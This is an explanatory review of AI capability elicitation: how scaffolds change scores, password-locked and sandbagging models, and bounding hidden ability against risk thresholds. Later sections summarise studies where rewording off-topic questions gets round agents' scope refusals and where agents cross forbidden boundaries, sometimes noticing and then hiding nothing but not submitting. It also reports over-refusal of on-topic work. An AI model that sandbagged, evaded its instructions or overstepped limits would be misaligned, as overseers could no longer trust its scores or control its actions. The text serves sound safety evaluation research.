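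One explanation for why some scaffolds are so much worse is that developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes planning, tool use, checking and error recovery moving from the scaffold into the model's weights. A model that does these things itself should do well in a plain loop. GPT-6 Astra fits this description. PI doesn't limit how long a command may run, but Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands there, and PI was its best scaffold on two of the three collections.

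If developers trained each model specifically for their own scaffold, we would expect it to do best there. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two collections, but OpenHands beat it on Terminal-Bench, and Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra. Still, training for one scaffold seems to have some effect. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system that trains a model while it works inside an existing scaffold. Further training with Polar raised a Qwen model's score by 0.6 points in the scaffold made for Qwen models and by 22.6 points in Codex. Perhaps the model had already learned to use the Qwen scaffold but had to learn Codex from scratch.

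But training for agent work can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5, a recent model that can work well as an agent, lost almost half its score when it moved from OpenHands to PI. Li and colleagues do not fully explain the drop.

Missing tools or context explain more of the large gaps. If this explanation is right, the gaps should shrink when the scaffolds provide the same tools and context, and in Starace's data they mostly do. Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold let it keep its earlier work. The agent that couldn't find the producer of *Blow Out* nearly always succeeded once its scaffold searched for the right name. In METR's test, all the scaffolds let the model act, see the result and continue for millions of tokens, and there was no clear difference between them.

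Haiku is the main exception. It scored about 25 points lower in the planner-then-executor than in Starace's other scaffold with a planner, though it had the same tools in both. In the planner-then-executor, the model writes its plan once, before it has seen any evidence, and is never prompted to revise it, so a weak model may be stuck with a poor plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the planner-then-executor than in the planner-actor-rater, so this structure doesn't always lower scores. Starace offers no tested explanation for either result.

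The type of task matters too, but it doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. Opus 5's scores in the four general scaffolds varied by 7 points on everyday computer tasks, 10 on professional ones and 27 on Terminal-Bench, so harder tasks may widen the gap. But Vats and Golev also used command-line tasks and found differences of 8 points or less, and METR's tasks include long ones, which would give a scaffold many chances to go wrong.

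The task more plausibly determines which omissions hurt. A scaffold that doesn't keep a record of earlier moves does no harm on a one-step question, but it is a serious handicap in a game whose rules the player has to discover. A missing time limit matters only if a command hangs. The model's training then affects whether it can work around the omission. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set its own time limits, while Kimi did not.

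### Whether stronger models vary less

Li and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that the gap shrinks as models improve. It would shrink if stronger models could work around any omission, and an ordinary test would then come closer to the latent capability. The table shows the difference between the best and worst of the four general scaffolds on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Everyday computer tasks (TUA-Bench) | Professional tasks (ALE-CLI) | Hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4) |
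|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 10 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 10 | 6 |

On the everyday tasks, the two strongest models' scores varied least between scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's score varied most and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model, varied least. DeepSeek's gap is small partly because it is measured in points, and a model that fails or solves nearly every task has little room to vary. DeepSeek solved two tasks in its worst scaffold and six in its best, so its score tripled but rose only 6 points.

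Other studies also differ on whether weaker or stronger models are more sensitive to the scaffold. Harness-Bench, another comparison that Li and colleagues summarise, found that weaker models were. ARC-AGI-3 is a clear counterexample, because GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored 37 points lower in the plainer scaffold.

*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested how six models responded to longer and stricter instructions. The 24 tasks involved reading and editing a small set of files, and every prompt contained the files and the task. One version of the prompt had only two lines. A middle version added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model was allowed to change. The strict version set out six stages, with criteria for success and rules for checking the work.

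Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 23 tasks with the short prompt, 14 with the middle one and 16 with the strict one. Qwen3.5-122B, which reasoned at length before answering, completed 21, 18 and 22. Gemma4:e2B, the smallest of the three with about 2 billion weights, completed 22 with each prompt. Between the short prompt and the strict one, Gemini's score fell by 7 tasks and Qwen's rose by 1. Each model attempted each task only once with each prompt, and Cho, the author, treats the results as preliminary.

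The evidence as a whole doesn't support a general rule that the gap shrinks as models get stronger. Stronger models can compensate for more of a scaffold's faults, but people also give them harder and longer tasks, where the remaining faults can do more harm.

### From a good scaffold to a narrow one

An owner might conclude from METR's results that the scaffold hardly matters, and so expect a model to score about as well in a narrow interpretability frame as anywhere else. A more dangerous conclusion from the same premise is that a low score in the narrow frame must come from the weights, so the model must be safe to use elsewhere.

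Both conclusions are mistaken, because METR compared only scaffolds designed to help the model. Claude Code, Codex, ReAct and Triframe all let it run commands, read the results, correct its mistakes and keep going for a long time. They differ in how they organise the work, and a capable model seems able to do much of that itself. A narrow scaffold, such as one that accepts only one-line descriptions, leaves the model no way to do most other work.

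In the earlier notation, suppose H₁ and H₂ are two good scaffolds and H₃ is a narrow one. The finding that J(M, H₁) and J(M, H₂) are close together doesn't limit how far J(M, H₃) may fall below them. It also doesn't show that the first two scores are near L(M, S), since both scaffolds might lack something the task needs.

None of these studies tested a deliberately narrow scaffold, but some suggest how sharply a restriction could lower a score. The Standard scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 let GPT-6 Astra make any move in the game and keep notes, but its score still fell by more than a third.

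Cho's results show that output rules can have a similar effect. All 18 of Gemini's failures with the two longer prompts were answers in the wrong format. On the four tasks that asked it to inspect files and report what it found, it succeeded every time with the short prompt and never with the strict one. On tasks that involved editing one file or correcting faulty content, its success rate was 100% with every prompt. Cho suspects that the long instructions led the model to describe its procedure instead of giving only the answer. A tester who had seen only the results from the strict prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't read a configuration file.

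Narrowing the scaffold doesn't always lower the score on the assigned job. Qwen3.5-122B did slightly better with the strict prompt and finished faster, and the one-shot version of Haklay and colleagues' interpretability agent roughly matched the one with tools. A model may therefore do its assigned work very well in a given scaffold and everything else very badly. The high score would show that the scaffold suits the job, but both the high score and the low ones would be almost no evidence of how the same model would do with a command line.

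## How close testers can get to a model's full ability

To learn how a model would do with a command line, a tester has to give it one. A thorough tester would also try other scaffolds, prompts and budgets, and perhaps some fine-tuning, as several developers' policies call for. The best score is still a lower bound on L(M, S).

A tester who wants to show that L(M, S) is at least 0.4 needs only one method in S that scores 0.4. To show that L(M, S) is at most 0.5, the tester has to rule out a higher score for every method in S, and S usually contains more prompts than anyone could run. An upper bound therefore takes the form

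L(M, S) ≤ J* + m

where J* is the best score found and m is an allowance for whatever the search missed. The test supplies J*. The size of m depends on how good the search is at finding ability that is there, and the scores alone can't settle this because the tester doesn't know L.

Researchers get around the problem by hiding an ability they know a model has. They then search for it without using that knowledge and compare what they recover with what they hid.

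### Abilities behind a password

Much of this work builds on Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A *password-locked model* does well at a task only when the prompt contains a password. To make one, the researchers took a capable model and trained it on pairs of prompts and answers, where x is a problem:

- without the password: (x, a weak answer to x)
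- with the password: (password + x + password, a strong answer to x)

For programming problems, the strong answers came from a fine-tuned copy of the capable model, which had 7 billion weights, and the weak answers came from a model with 1 billion. The researchers had first trained the small model on the problems, because without training it often didn't make a meaningful attempt. The locked model learned to write good code when it saw the password and to imitate the small model when it didn't. Anyone with the password could check that the locked model could still write good code.

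Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning the locked model on *demonstrations*, which are problems paired with good answers. They did this for programming, competition mathematics, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and multiple-choice exam questions.

A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the exam questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a long answer carries more information and is harder to memorise than an exam answer, which is just a letter. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must mostly have restored an ability the researchers knew was already there.

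The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Password-locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below the level they reached with the password, however many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which testers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

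Even good demonstrations only partly worked for the task of explaining mistakes in code. The strong answers for this task came from a model that the researchers had trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it examples to copy. Demonstrations from another source left a large gap, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate them well. The gap nearly closed when the researchers used the strong model's own answers, but a tester looking for an unknown ability doesn't have such answers.

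The recovery often carried over to other locked abilities. After training on 512 mathematics problems from one topic or difficulty level, a locked model did about as well on the others as if it had trained on all of them. When the researchers locked both programming and mathematics in one model, demonstrations of one could unlock the other. Transfer between exam subjects was less consistent. Unlocking one ability sometimes restored others that had different passwords, but the locks in that experiment were weaker, in that models scored higher without the password and lower with it. Training on a subject outside the locked ones was not very effective.

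Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning for cases where a tester can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided the model's starting answers were good enough. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a small model that was very bad at the subject.

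Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a locked model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in a round of 640 attempts is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴⁰, or about 6%, so most rounds would contain no correct answer to reward. A scorer that gave partial credit might help, but in these experiments it only sped up training somewhat.

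### Harder locks and larger models

How easily an ability comes back depends partly on how the researchers hid it. Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, so a lock added to a finished model may be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later, but the number was still small.

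*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a method called *circuit breaking* to an ordinary password lock. The extra training makes the model's internal activity, as well as its output, differ when the password is absent, on the assumption that this makes the hidden ability harder to recover. The paper also uses a method of elicitation in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. This needs no demonstrations or training, but recovers only part of the hidden ability.

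*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, provides the best evidence on larger models. A model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and they use locked models to imitate this behavior. Two of the study's models were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many weights as the locked models from 2024. One, Cedar, performed like a much smaller model on many tasks unless it received its password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on Intercode CTF, a set of security challenges in which an agent uses a command line and Python to find a hidden piece of text.

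For each task, the testers fine-tuned the model for many passes on a single successful attempt by a Claude model and kept the highest-scoring version. Cedar then did better on every task than it had with its password. Oak improved by about 35 percentage points on the security challenges, but the researchers ran that test after the exercise had ended, when they knew which model was which.

Oak's password, however, raised its score by only 13 points, so the training added far more than the researchers had hidden. The score with the password is only a lower bound because it comes from one particular prompt, and the original model may have had an elicitation gap before the researchers locked it. The demonstration may also have taught Oak something. Choosing the best of several versions by their test scores makes the result look better than it would on new tasks.

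In tic-tac-toe, a demonstration did more than elicit ability the models already had. A single example brought most of the models, including ones with no hidden ability, close to a perfect score. The opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could get a good result every time by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The demonstration therefore gave models the answer, as a scaffold does when its prompts contain the answers.

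Prompting was much less reliable than training. The testers tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Cedar gained less from these prompts than two ordinary models did. Many prompts that should have made no difference raised ordinary models' scores, and different models responded to different prompts. A tester who relied on prompts alone would have badly underestimated Cedar.

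Cedar's recovery carried over between tasks, as in the 2024 experiments. After training on one answer to a hard science question, it scored 17 points higher on the security challenges. Oak's recovery did not carry over to the security challenges. Training on one reasoning problem raised its score by 7 points on similar problems but not at all on those challenges. A tester who had no demonstration of the dangerous task, and trained Oak on a safer task instead, would have missed its hidden ability.

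Taylor and colleagues also trained their models to stop refusing harmful requests. The models stopped refusing, but their scores mostly fell. Earlier researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), had recovered locked abilities in this way. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the earlier training examples were closer to the tests. They cite *The Elicitation Game* and Greenblatt and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples of the task itself works well.

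This is encouraging for testers who can write down a correct answer. It helps less with open-ended work such as research, where an ideal demonstration may not exist and even judging the result is hard. Fine-tuning on another model's work can also disrupt the way a model has learned to reason. The study used only two locked models from one family, so we can't tell from it how often the method would fail.

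### What a very small change can show

Outside these experiments, the tester doesn't know whether fine-tuning has recovered an ability or taught a new one. One clue is how much the training has to change the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures the gap in performance between a model that has had only its initial training and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) closed up to half the gap. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a small fraction of each model's parameters, closed 95% of it.

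Such a small change suggests that the ability was already present. If each parameter takes 16 bits to store, a hundred of them hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. The rules of algebra and a stock of worked examples would not fit in that space. If the changed model can solve algebra problems, most of what it uses must be in the weights that the training did not change.

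Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the number lower still. They changed each of a model's weight matrices W according to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard way of breaking W into its most important directions, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices share. Reinforcement learning on just 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. The formula spreads each number across whole matrices, so adjusting these 13 numbers slightly changes most of the weights in those matrices.

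On six mathematics tests, including much harder ones, the same model averaged 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Training on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on a worked solution makes the model absorb irrelevant details of wording, while a reward indicates only what succeeded.

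They theorize, much like the argument from size, that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change. For example, a model may need only a small change to write longer answers, which tend to be more accurate. Larger models also needed smaller changes to get close to their best performance, as we might expect if they already contain more of what a task requires.

But this inference calls for caution, because a short set of instructions can add a real ability if the rest of the system can carry them out. The breadth-first search described earlier takes only a few lines of code, yet a system that can look up single links can't find routes without it. Similarly, a hundred parameters couldn't hold much knowledge, but they might hold a useful procedure for combining what the model knows. Whether that counts as drawing out an ability or adding one is the same dispute as before.

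The measured gap may also be partly due to formatting. A model that has had only its initial training may know an answer but fail to give it in the required form, and a few bytes could easily fix that. The school mathematics result hints at this. Morris and colleagues started from a score of 76%, but they also list 88.2%, taken from earlier work, for the same model on the same test before their training. If the difference is due to the prompt or the scoring, much of the gain from training 13 numbers was available without that training.

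Another possible explanation is that Qwen models had seen similar problems in their initial training; Llama models responded much less to the smallest changes. Morris and colleagues also tested only mathematics, so their result may not extend to agent tasks. *Quantifying Elicitation* reports a similar pattern across several domains and model families, which makes it less likely that one contaminated test is responsible.

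A more direct approach is to measure how much information the training examples supplied. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this:

EDL = the sum, over all training examples, of (ℓᵢ − ℓ_final)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i, which measures in bits how badly the model predicts the answer just before it trains on that example. The loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right answer and large when it gives that answer a low probability. ℓ_final is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum estimates how much the model learned that helps it with new examples.

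Suppose two models both start at 4 bits per answer and finish at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its EDL is 3 bits. The second improves steadily and averages about 1.5 bits above its final level, so its EDL is about 1,500 bits. Their scores before and after training could be identical, but it is natural to say that the first model already had the ability and the second had to learn it.

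*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models. Models that already had the relevant knowledge needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a given performance than models that didn't, and sometimes one example was enough. Controlled experiments tied the difference to this prior knowledge.

The measure is better at showing that an ability was present than that it was absent. A sudden jump after one example is hard to explain unless the model already had most of what it needed, though the jump might still be mostly a matter of formatting, which Donoway and colleagues treat separately. Slow learning could mean that the model lacked the ability or that the demonstrations were poor, as they were when locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B.

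Whether an ability is latent or has to be taught matters for safety because it affects who can get at it. Somebody with a few examples and little money may be able to unlock a latent ability. Teaching a new one takes much more data, and a developer can better predict how much. For a tester trying to set an upper bound, a quick gain from a small change shows that the earlier scores were far too low, and there may be other small changes that nobody has tried.

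### Attackers and unfamiliar inputs

An upper bound may have to cover two dangers, which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats separately. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that people could get out of a model by modifying it or interacting with it. In the earlier notation, it estimates how high J(M, H) could go if people changed H or fine-tuned M. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates how dangerous the model might be if something in its ordinary inputs triggered behaviour that the tests had missed. This could happen even if nobody changed M or H, because the tasks in use may differ from the tasks in the test.

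A coding agent might fail when a tester asks it outright to break into a server, but succeed when the same steps come up during routine maintenance. Expert attackers might discover this, but they might also spend all their time improving scaffolds and never test the agent on a maintenance task.

A developer estimates what attackers could do with a model by hiring a team to play them. The estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as the real attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who would probably be fewer and less skilled. The contractors can also read any new research available to the terrorists.

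Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no testing team can stand in for everyone who might improve the model over the following years. If the weights stay on secure servers, the developer can repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. Each round then has to account only for improvements made before the next one.

The estimate for unfamiliar inputs depends on claims about the model that are harder to check. One approach is to prompt a version of the model trained to help with any request. The developer lists reasons this version might still underperform, such as a leftover reluctance to do harm or a habit of imitating human limitations, and argues that training has removed most of them. This argument depends on the list being complete, and it also needs evidence that the remaining reasons are unlikely to apply.

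Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This assumes that whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back on the training examples, so that the training has something to correct. With few tasks, that can easily be false. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model may be held back on only one of the other five. Oak, for example, hid its ability on one task, and training on others didn't restore it.

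The training also has to reward the model's best work. Training on human demonstrations may not do this if the model works best in a way that people don't. Redwood Research notes that agents in one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to copy the humans could make it perform worse, and the tester would then mistake the lower score for a limit on the model's ability.

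Finally, the training has to work. A handful of demonstrations may be too few. If the model fails to show its ability on only a few tasks, this has little effect on the average that training optimizes, so training may not correct it. Those rare failures could still matter a great deal if the risk depends on whether the model can do any one of many dangerous things.

Developers can test these assumptions with password-locked models by locking a model in several ways and checking whether the same procedure recovers each ability. But these models are designed to underperform, and a model that underperforms for natural reasons may not respond to training in the same way. Researchers also have to know how to bring out an ability before they can hide it, so these experiments can't show that a test would reveal an ability nobody has ever managed to bring out.

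### A score of 44% against a threshold of 50%

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has decided that a model needs stronger protection if it can solve 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. An agent built on the model solves 12% of them in its narrow scaffold. In the best scaffold the testers can find, the model solves 31%, and after some fine-tuning it solves 44%.

The testers can conclude that the model can reach about 44% with methods like theirs, but they can't rule out that it could reach 50%. The narrow scaffold hid at least 32 of those 44 points, so the 12% score was almost no guide to what the weights make possible. The scores also don't show that the original model already had all of this ability, since the fine-tuning may have taught it something. That uncertainty makes little difference to the risk from someone who steals the weights, because they could do the same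 fine-tuning.

Which score matters depends on what other people will be able to change.

| What people could change | Most relevant score | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the weights and the scaffold are both secure | 12% | 38 points |
| The scaffold, but not the weights | 31% | 19 points |
| The scaffold and the weights | 44% | 6 points |

The developer has to justify its choice of row with evidence about security, not with the scores. Even in the first row, the model may receive inputs that the testers didn't try.

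If people could change the weights, the developer would have six points to spare and would have to argue that a better search would have added less than that. The part of those six points that the developer reserves for errors in the test is a *safety margin*. Redwood Research observes that if the margin is large enough, the testers don't need to recover all of the model's ability.

Chance alone might account for the six-point gap between the 44% score and the threshold. If the 44% comes from 100 tasks, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 54%, which includes the threshold. With 1,000 tasks, the interval would be about 41% to 47%.

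The search so far also weakens the developer's case. Fine-tuning added 13 points to the best scaffold's score, and another improvement half that size would take the model past 50%. The developer's case would be stronger if several other teams had each spent weeks trying to raise the score and added only a point or two between them. The teams should work independently, because people who share ideas, or use the same model to write their scaffolds, are likely to miss the same things.

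Hide-and-recover experiments can estimate the allowance m. The developer could lock the ability to do similar tasks behind a password in copies of this model, then ask testers without the password to recover it with the same methods. Suppose they always reach at least 90% of the score that the password gives. If their search did equally well on the real model, its full ability would be at most 44/0.9, or about 48.9%, which is just below the threshold. If they reached only 80%, the limit would be 55%. The limit equals the threshold when testers reach 88%, or 94% if the developer allows for chance by starting from 47% instead of 44%.

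Even if the search succeeded in all twenty of twenty such experiments, it could still fail about one time in seven (at 95% confidence). The score with the password may also be too low, as it was for Oak. If so, the testers recovered a smaller share of the full ability than they thought. The calculation also assumes that the real model's hidden ability, if it has any, is about as easy to recover as the abilities the developer locked.

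The developer then has to show that the threshold is set at the right level. Solving half of the test tasks is only a stand-in for causing harm. If the real tasks are easier than the test, 44% may already be too high, and if they are much harder, the developer's margin is larger than six points.

Any margin also shrinks as methods improve. If new scaffolds and training recipes added one point a month, a six-point margin would last six months, with no allowance for chance or a poor search. A developer who can't justify a margin that small should protect the model as if it had already reached 50%.

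## Whether a narrow task instruction holds in use

An owner who relies on a narrow scaffold needs its limits to hold while the agent works. If those limits are only instructions, with no software enforcing them, they hold only as long as the model follows them. An agent that scored low on dangerous tasks only because of such instructions could score higher if the model stopped following them.

### Agents with one job

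Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OFFTOPICEVAL*, tested whether an agent with one job refuses unrelated requests. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including a human-resources helper, a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt described the agent's role, what it should and shouldn't answer, and how to resist manipulation. It also gave a standard reply for out-of-scope requests and examples of good answers and refusals. The prompt alone restricted each agent to its job, but it was much more detailed than a one-line instruction to stay on topic.

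Each agent was supposed to answer 50 on-topic questions and refuse 3,351 off-topic ones. The off-topic questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Lei and colleagues also prepared a second version of each off-topic question that asked for the same thing but looked on-topic for the agent. In an automated check, the content of the two versions matched in about 98.6% of cases.

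Let A be the percentage of on-topic questions that an agent answers. Let R be the percentage of off-topic questions that it refuses, averaged over the plain and reworded versions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

An agent scores 0 if it answers every question (R is 0) or refuses every question (A is 0). Refusing half of all questions at random would score 50. Llama-3.3 70B answered 99.62% of the on-topic questions and refused 69.73% of the plain off-topic ones, but only 4.21% of the reworded ones. This gives it an R of 36.97 and a score of 53.93.

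Lei and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones. The table shows the English results, as percentages, for all six closed models and four of the open-weight ones.

| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
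| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
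| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (open) | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

Lei and colleagues write that, on average, models failed to refuse 12.24% of plain off-topic questions and that the failure rate rose to 70.72% for reworded ones. These headline figures describe only three large models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. The 70.72 is the drop in their refusal rate in percentage points; according to the paper's own results, these models failed to refuse 82.96% of the reworded questions. Across the twelve open models in the main comparison, the average failure rates are about 30% for plain questions and 74% for reworded ones.

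The combined score can hide a failure of this size. Qwen-3 235B answered 71% of the reworded off-topic questions but still scored almost 78, because it did nearly perfectly on everything else. GPT-4o mini scored about the same. It refused most off-topic questions, reworded or not, but it also refused more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer.

The best closed models did far better, and newer models may do better still. But Lei and colleagues used further rewording to get flagship models to answer a programming question outside the agent's job, so even a score of 97 doesn't mean the instruction would hold against someone who keeps trying.

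### What refusals reveal about ability

When an agent working as a bank helper correctly answers a chemistry question, it shows that its model can still use its knowledge of chemistry under a narrow system prompt. The prompt instructed the model not to use that knowledge but didn't remove it, so the only failure was that the model didn't refuse. The score counts refusals and doesn't grade the answers, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's usual performance remains under the prompt.

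A correct refusal is much less informative. With the same weights and system prompt, Qwen-3 235B refused 99.32% of the plain questions and 28.70% of the reworded ones. It must therefore have refused at least 70% of the questions in one form and answered them in the other.

A tester who used only the plain questions would have seen Qwen answer fewer than one exam question in a hundred. Random guessing would get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so it would be a mistake to treat this score as a measure of the model's knowledge. The mistake is obvious here because it is well known that large models can answer exam questions. It would be harder to spot with an ability that nobody had measured before, since a model that doesn't know the answer and one that knows but declines can give the same refusal.

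Refusals also depend on earlier turns in the conversation. Lei and colleagues asked the human-resources agent a reworded off-topic question that it had previously answered wrongly, then asked it more off-topic questions. Llama-3.3 70B had refused 99.60% of plain off-topic questions in this role, but after wrongly answering one reworded question it refused only 52.99%. Its refusals of reworded questions fell from 68.92% to 2.79%. Gemma-3 27B still refused nearly all of the plain questions, but far fewer of the reworded ones than before.

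The most likely explanation is that the lapse stays in the context and the model imitates it. If so, a scaffold that starts a fresh context for each job would stop one lapse from leading to the next. An interpretability agent could easily start afresh for each neural-network feature, but an agent on a long investigation could not, because it depends on its earlier notes.

### Adding a reminder

Lei and colleagues also tried to get models to follow the instructions more reliably without training them. In one method, the scaffold adds a reminder after the user's question to return to the system prompt before responding. In another, the scaffold prompts the model to restate the question in its shortest form before answering. The table shows how the system-prompt reminder affected five models in English.

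| Model | On-topic questions answered, before and after | Reworded off-topic questions refused, before and after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 → 98.29 | 4.21 → 85.43 | +41.07 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.57 → 86.19 | 23.95 → 96.80 | +26.76 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 → 98.19 | 63.35 → 73.36 | +2.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 → 56.57 | 37.32 → 93.81 | −8.46 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.71 → 37.14 | 18.21 → 69.30 | −12.73 |

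One added sentence raised Llama's combined score by 41 points and its refusal rate for reworded questions by 81 points. Llama could evidently already identify most of these questions as off-topic, and the added sentence was enough to make it refuse them.

The same reminder made Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma refuse on-topic questions as well. The damage could be severe in other languages. Mistral 24B answered 67% of on-topic questions in Hindi without the reminder and only 19% with it. Asking the model to restate the question usually had milder effects, with gains of up to 23 points in English and a loss of 6 points for Gemma. An owner would therefore have to test a reminder on the particular model and check the agent's assigned work as well as its refusals.

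Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control in a way that could also affect serious limits. This is plausible, but exam questions are weak evidence for it. A model might answer a forbidden chemistry question because the answer is harmless, and still refuse a dangerous request in the same role. These agents also only answered questions, while an agent with tools can break an instruction through its actions, even if nobody asks it to.

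### A boundary between an agent and its goal

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of agent on 30 simulated security reviews of web services. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text to confirm a reported weakness, but it can reach the text only by doing something its instructions forbid. An agent that follows its instructions has to stop and fail the task.

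Each task comes in three versions with the same environment and goal. One has no restrictions and measures capability. The other two state the same boundary, once in a casual message and once in a formal document. Caldwell and colleagues ran eight models three times on each version of each task, 2,160 runs in total. They used the same scaffold for every model and allowed up to 100 tool calls per run.

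If an agent finds and submits the hidden text despite the boundary, it must have crossed it. A simple program can check for this, but it misses an agent that crosses the boundary and still fails. For the remaining runs, a Claude model read the full record and decided whether any action had broken the instructions. If m is the share of runs with a violation that the program confirmed, and q is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flagged, the total violation rate is

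V = m + (1 − m)q

For Claude Opus 4.8, m was 9.4% and q was 22.7%, so V was 30.0%. *Adherence*, the share of runs without a violation, was 70.0%.

The program confirmed 227 violations across all the models, and the judge found another 331. In 46 of those 331 runs, the agent found the hidden text by forbidden means but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents cross the boundary, recognise that they had, and spend the rest of the run looking for a permitted route. A tester who checked only the final result would have counted these runs as harmless failures.

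The judge was somewhat too strict. A security expert reviewed 100 of the remaining runs and confirmed violations in 36 of the 50 that the judge had flagged, but found none in the 50 that it had cleared. Correcting for these false positives raises Opus 4.8's adherence from 70.0% to 77.4%.

Caldwell and colleagues have a different reason for treating the violation rates as an upper bound. Every task forces the agent to choose between achieving the goal and respecting the boundary. In ordinary work, an agent can usually finish without breaking its instructions. An agent that finds a permitted route has less reason to look for a forbidden one, so it should cross the boundary less often than in these tasks.

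This is a reasonable expectation, but not a mathematical bound. An agent might take a forbidden shortcut because it is easier than the permitted route. The tasks also resembled hacking contests, so the models may have suspected a test. Caldwell and colleagues point out that this suspicion could have made the models more or less cautious than they would be with a real client.

### Whether abler models stray more

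Capability in the unrestricted version ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and adherence ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. The table's last column divides each model's success rate with the boundary by its success rate without one.

| Model | Success without a boundary | Success despite the boundary | Adherence | Success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 70.0% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% | 45% |
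| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 42.8% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 55.0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 65.0% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 60.6% | 45% |
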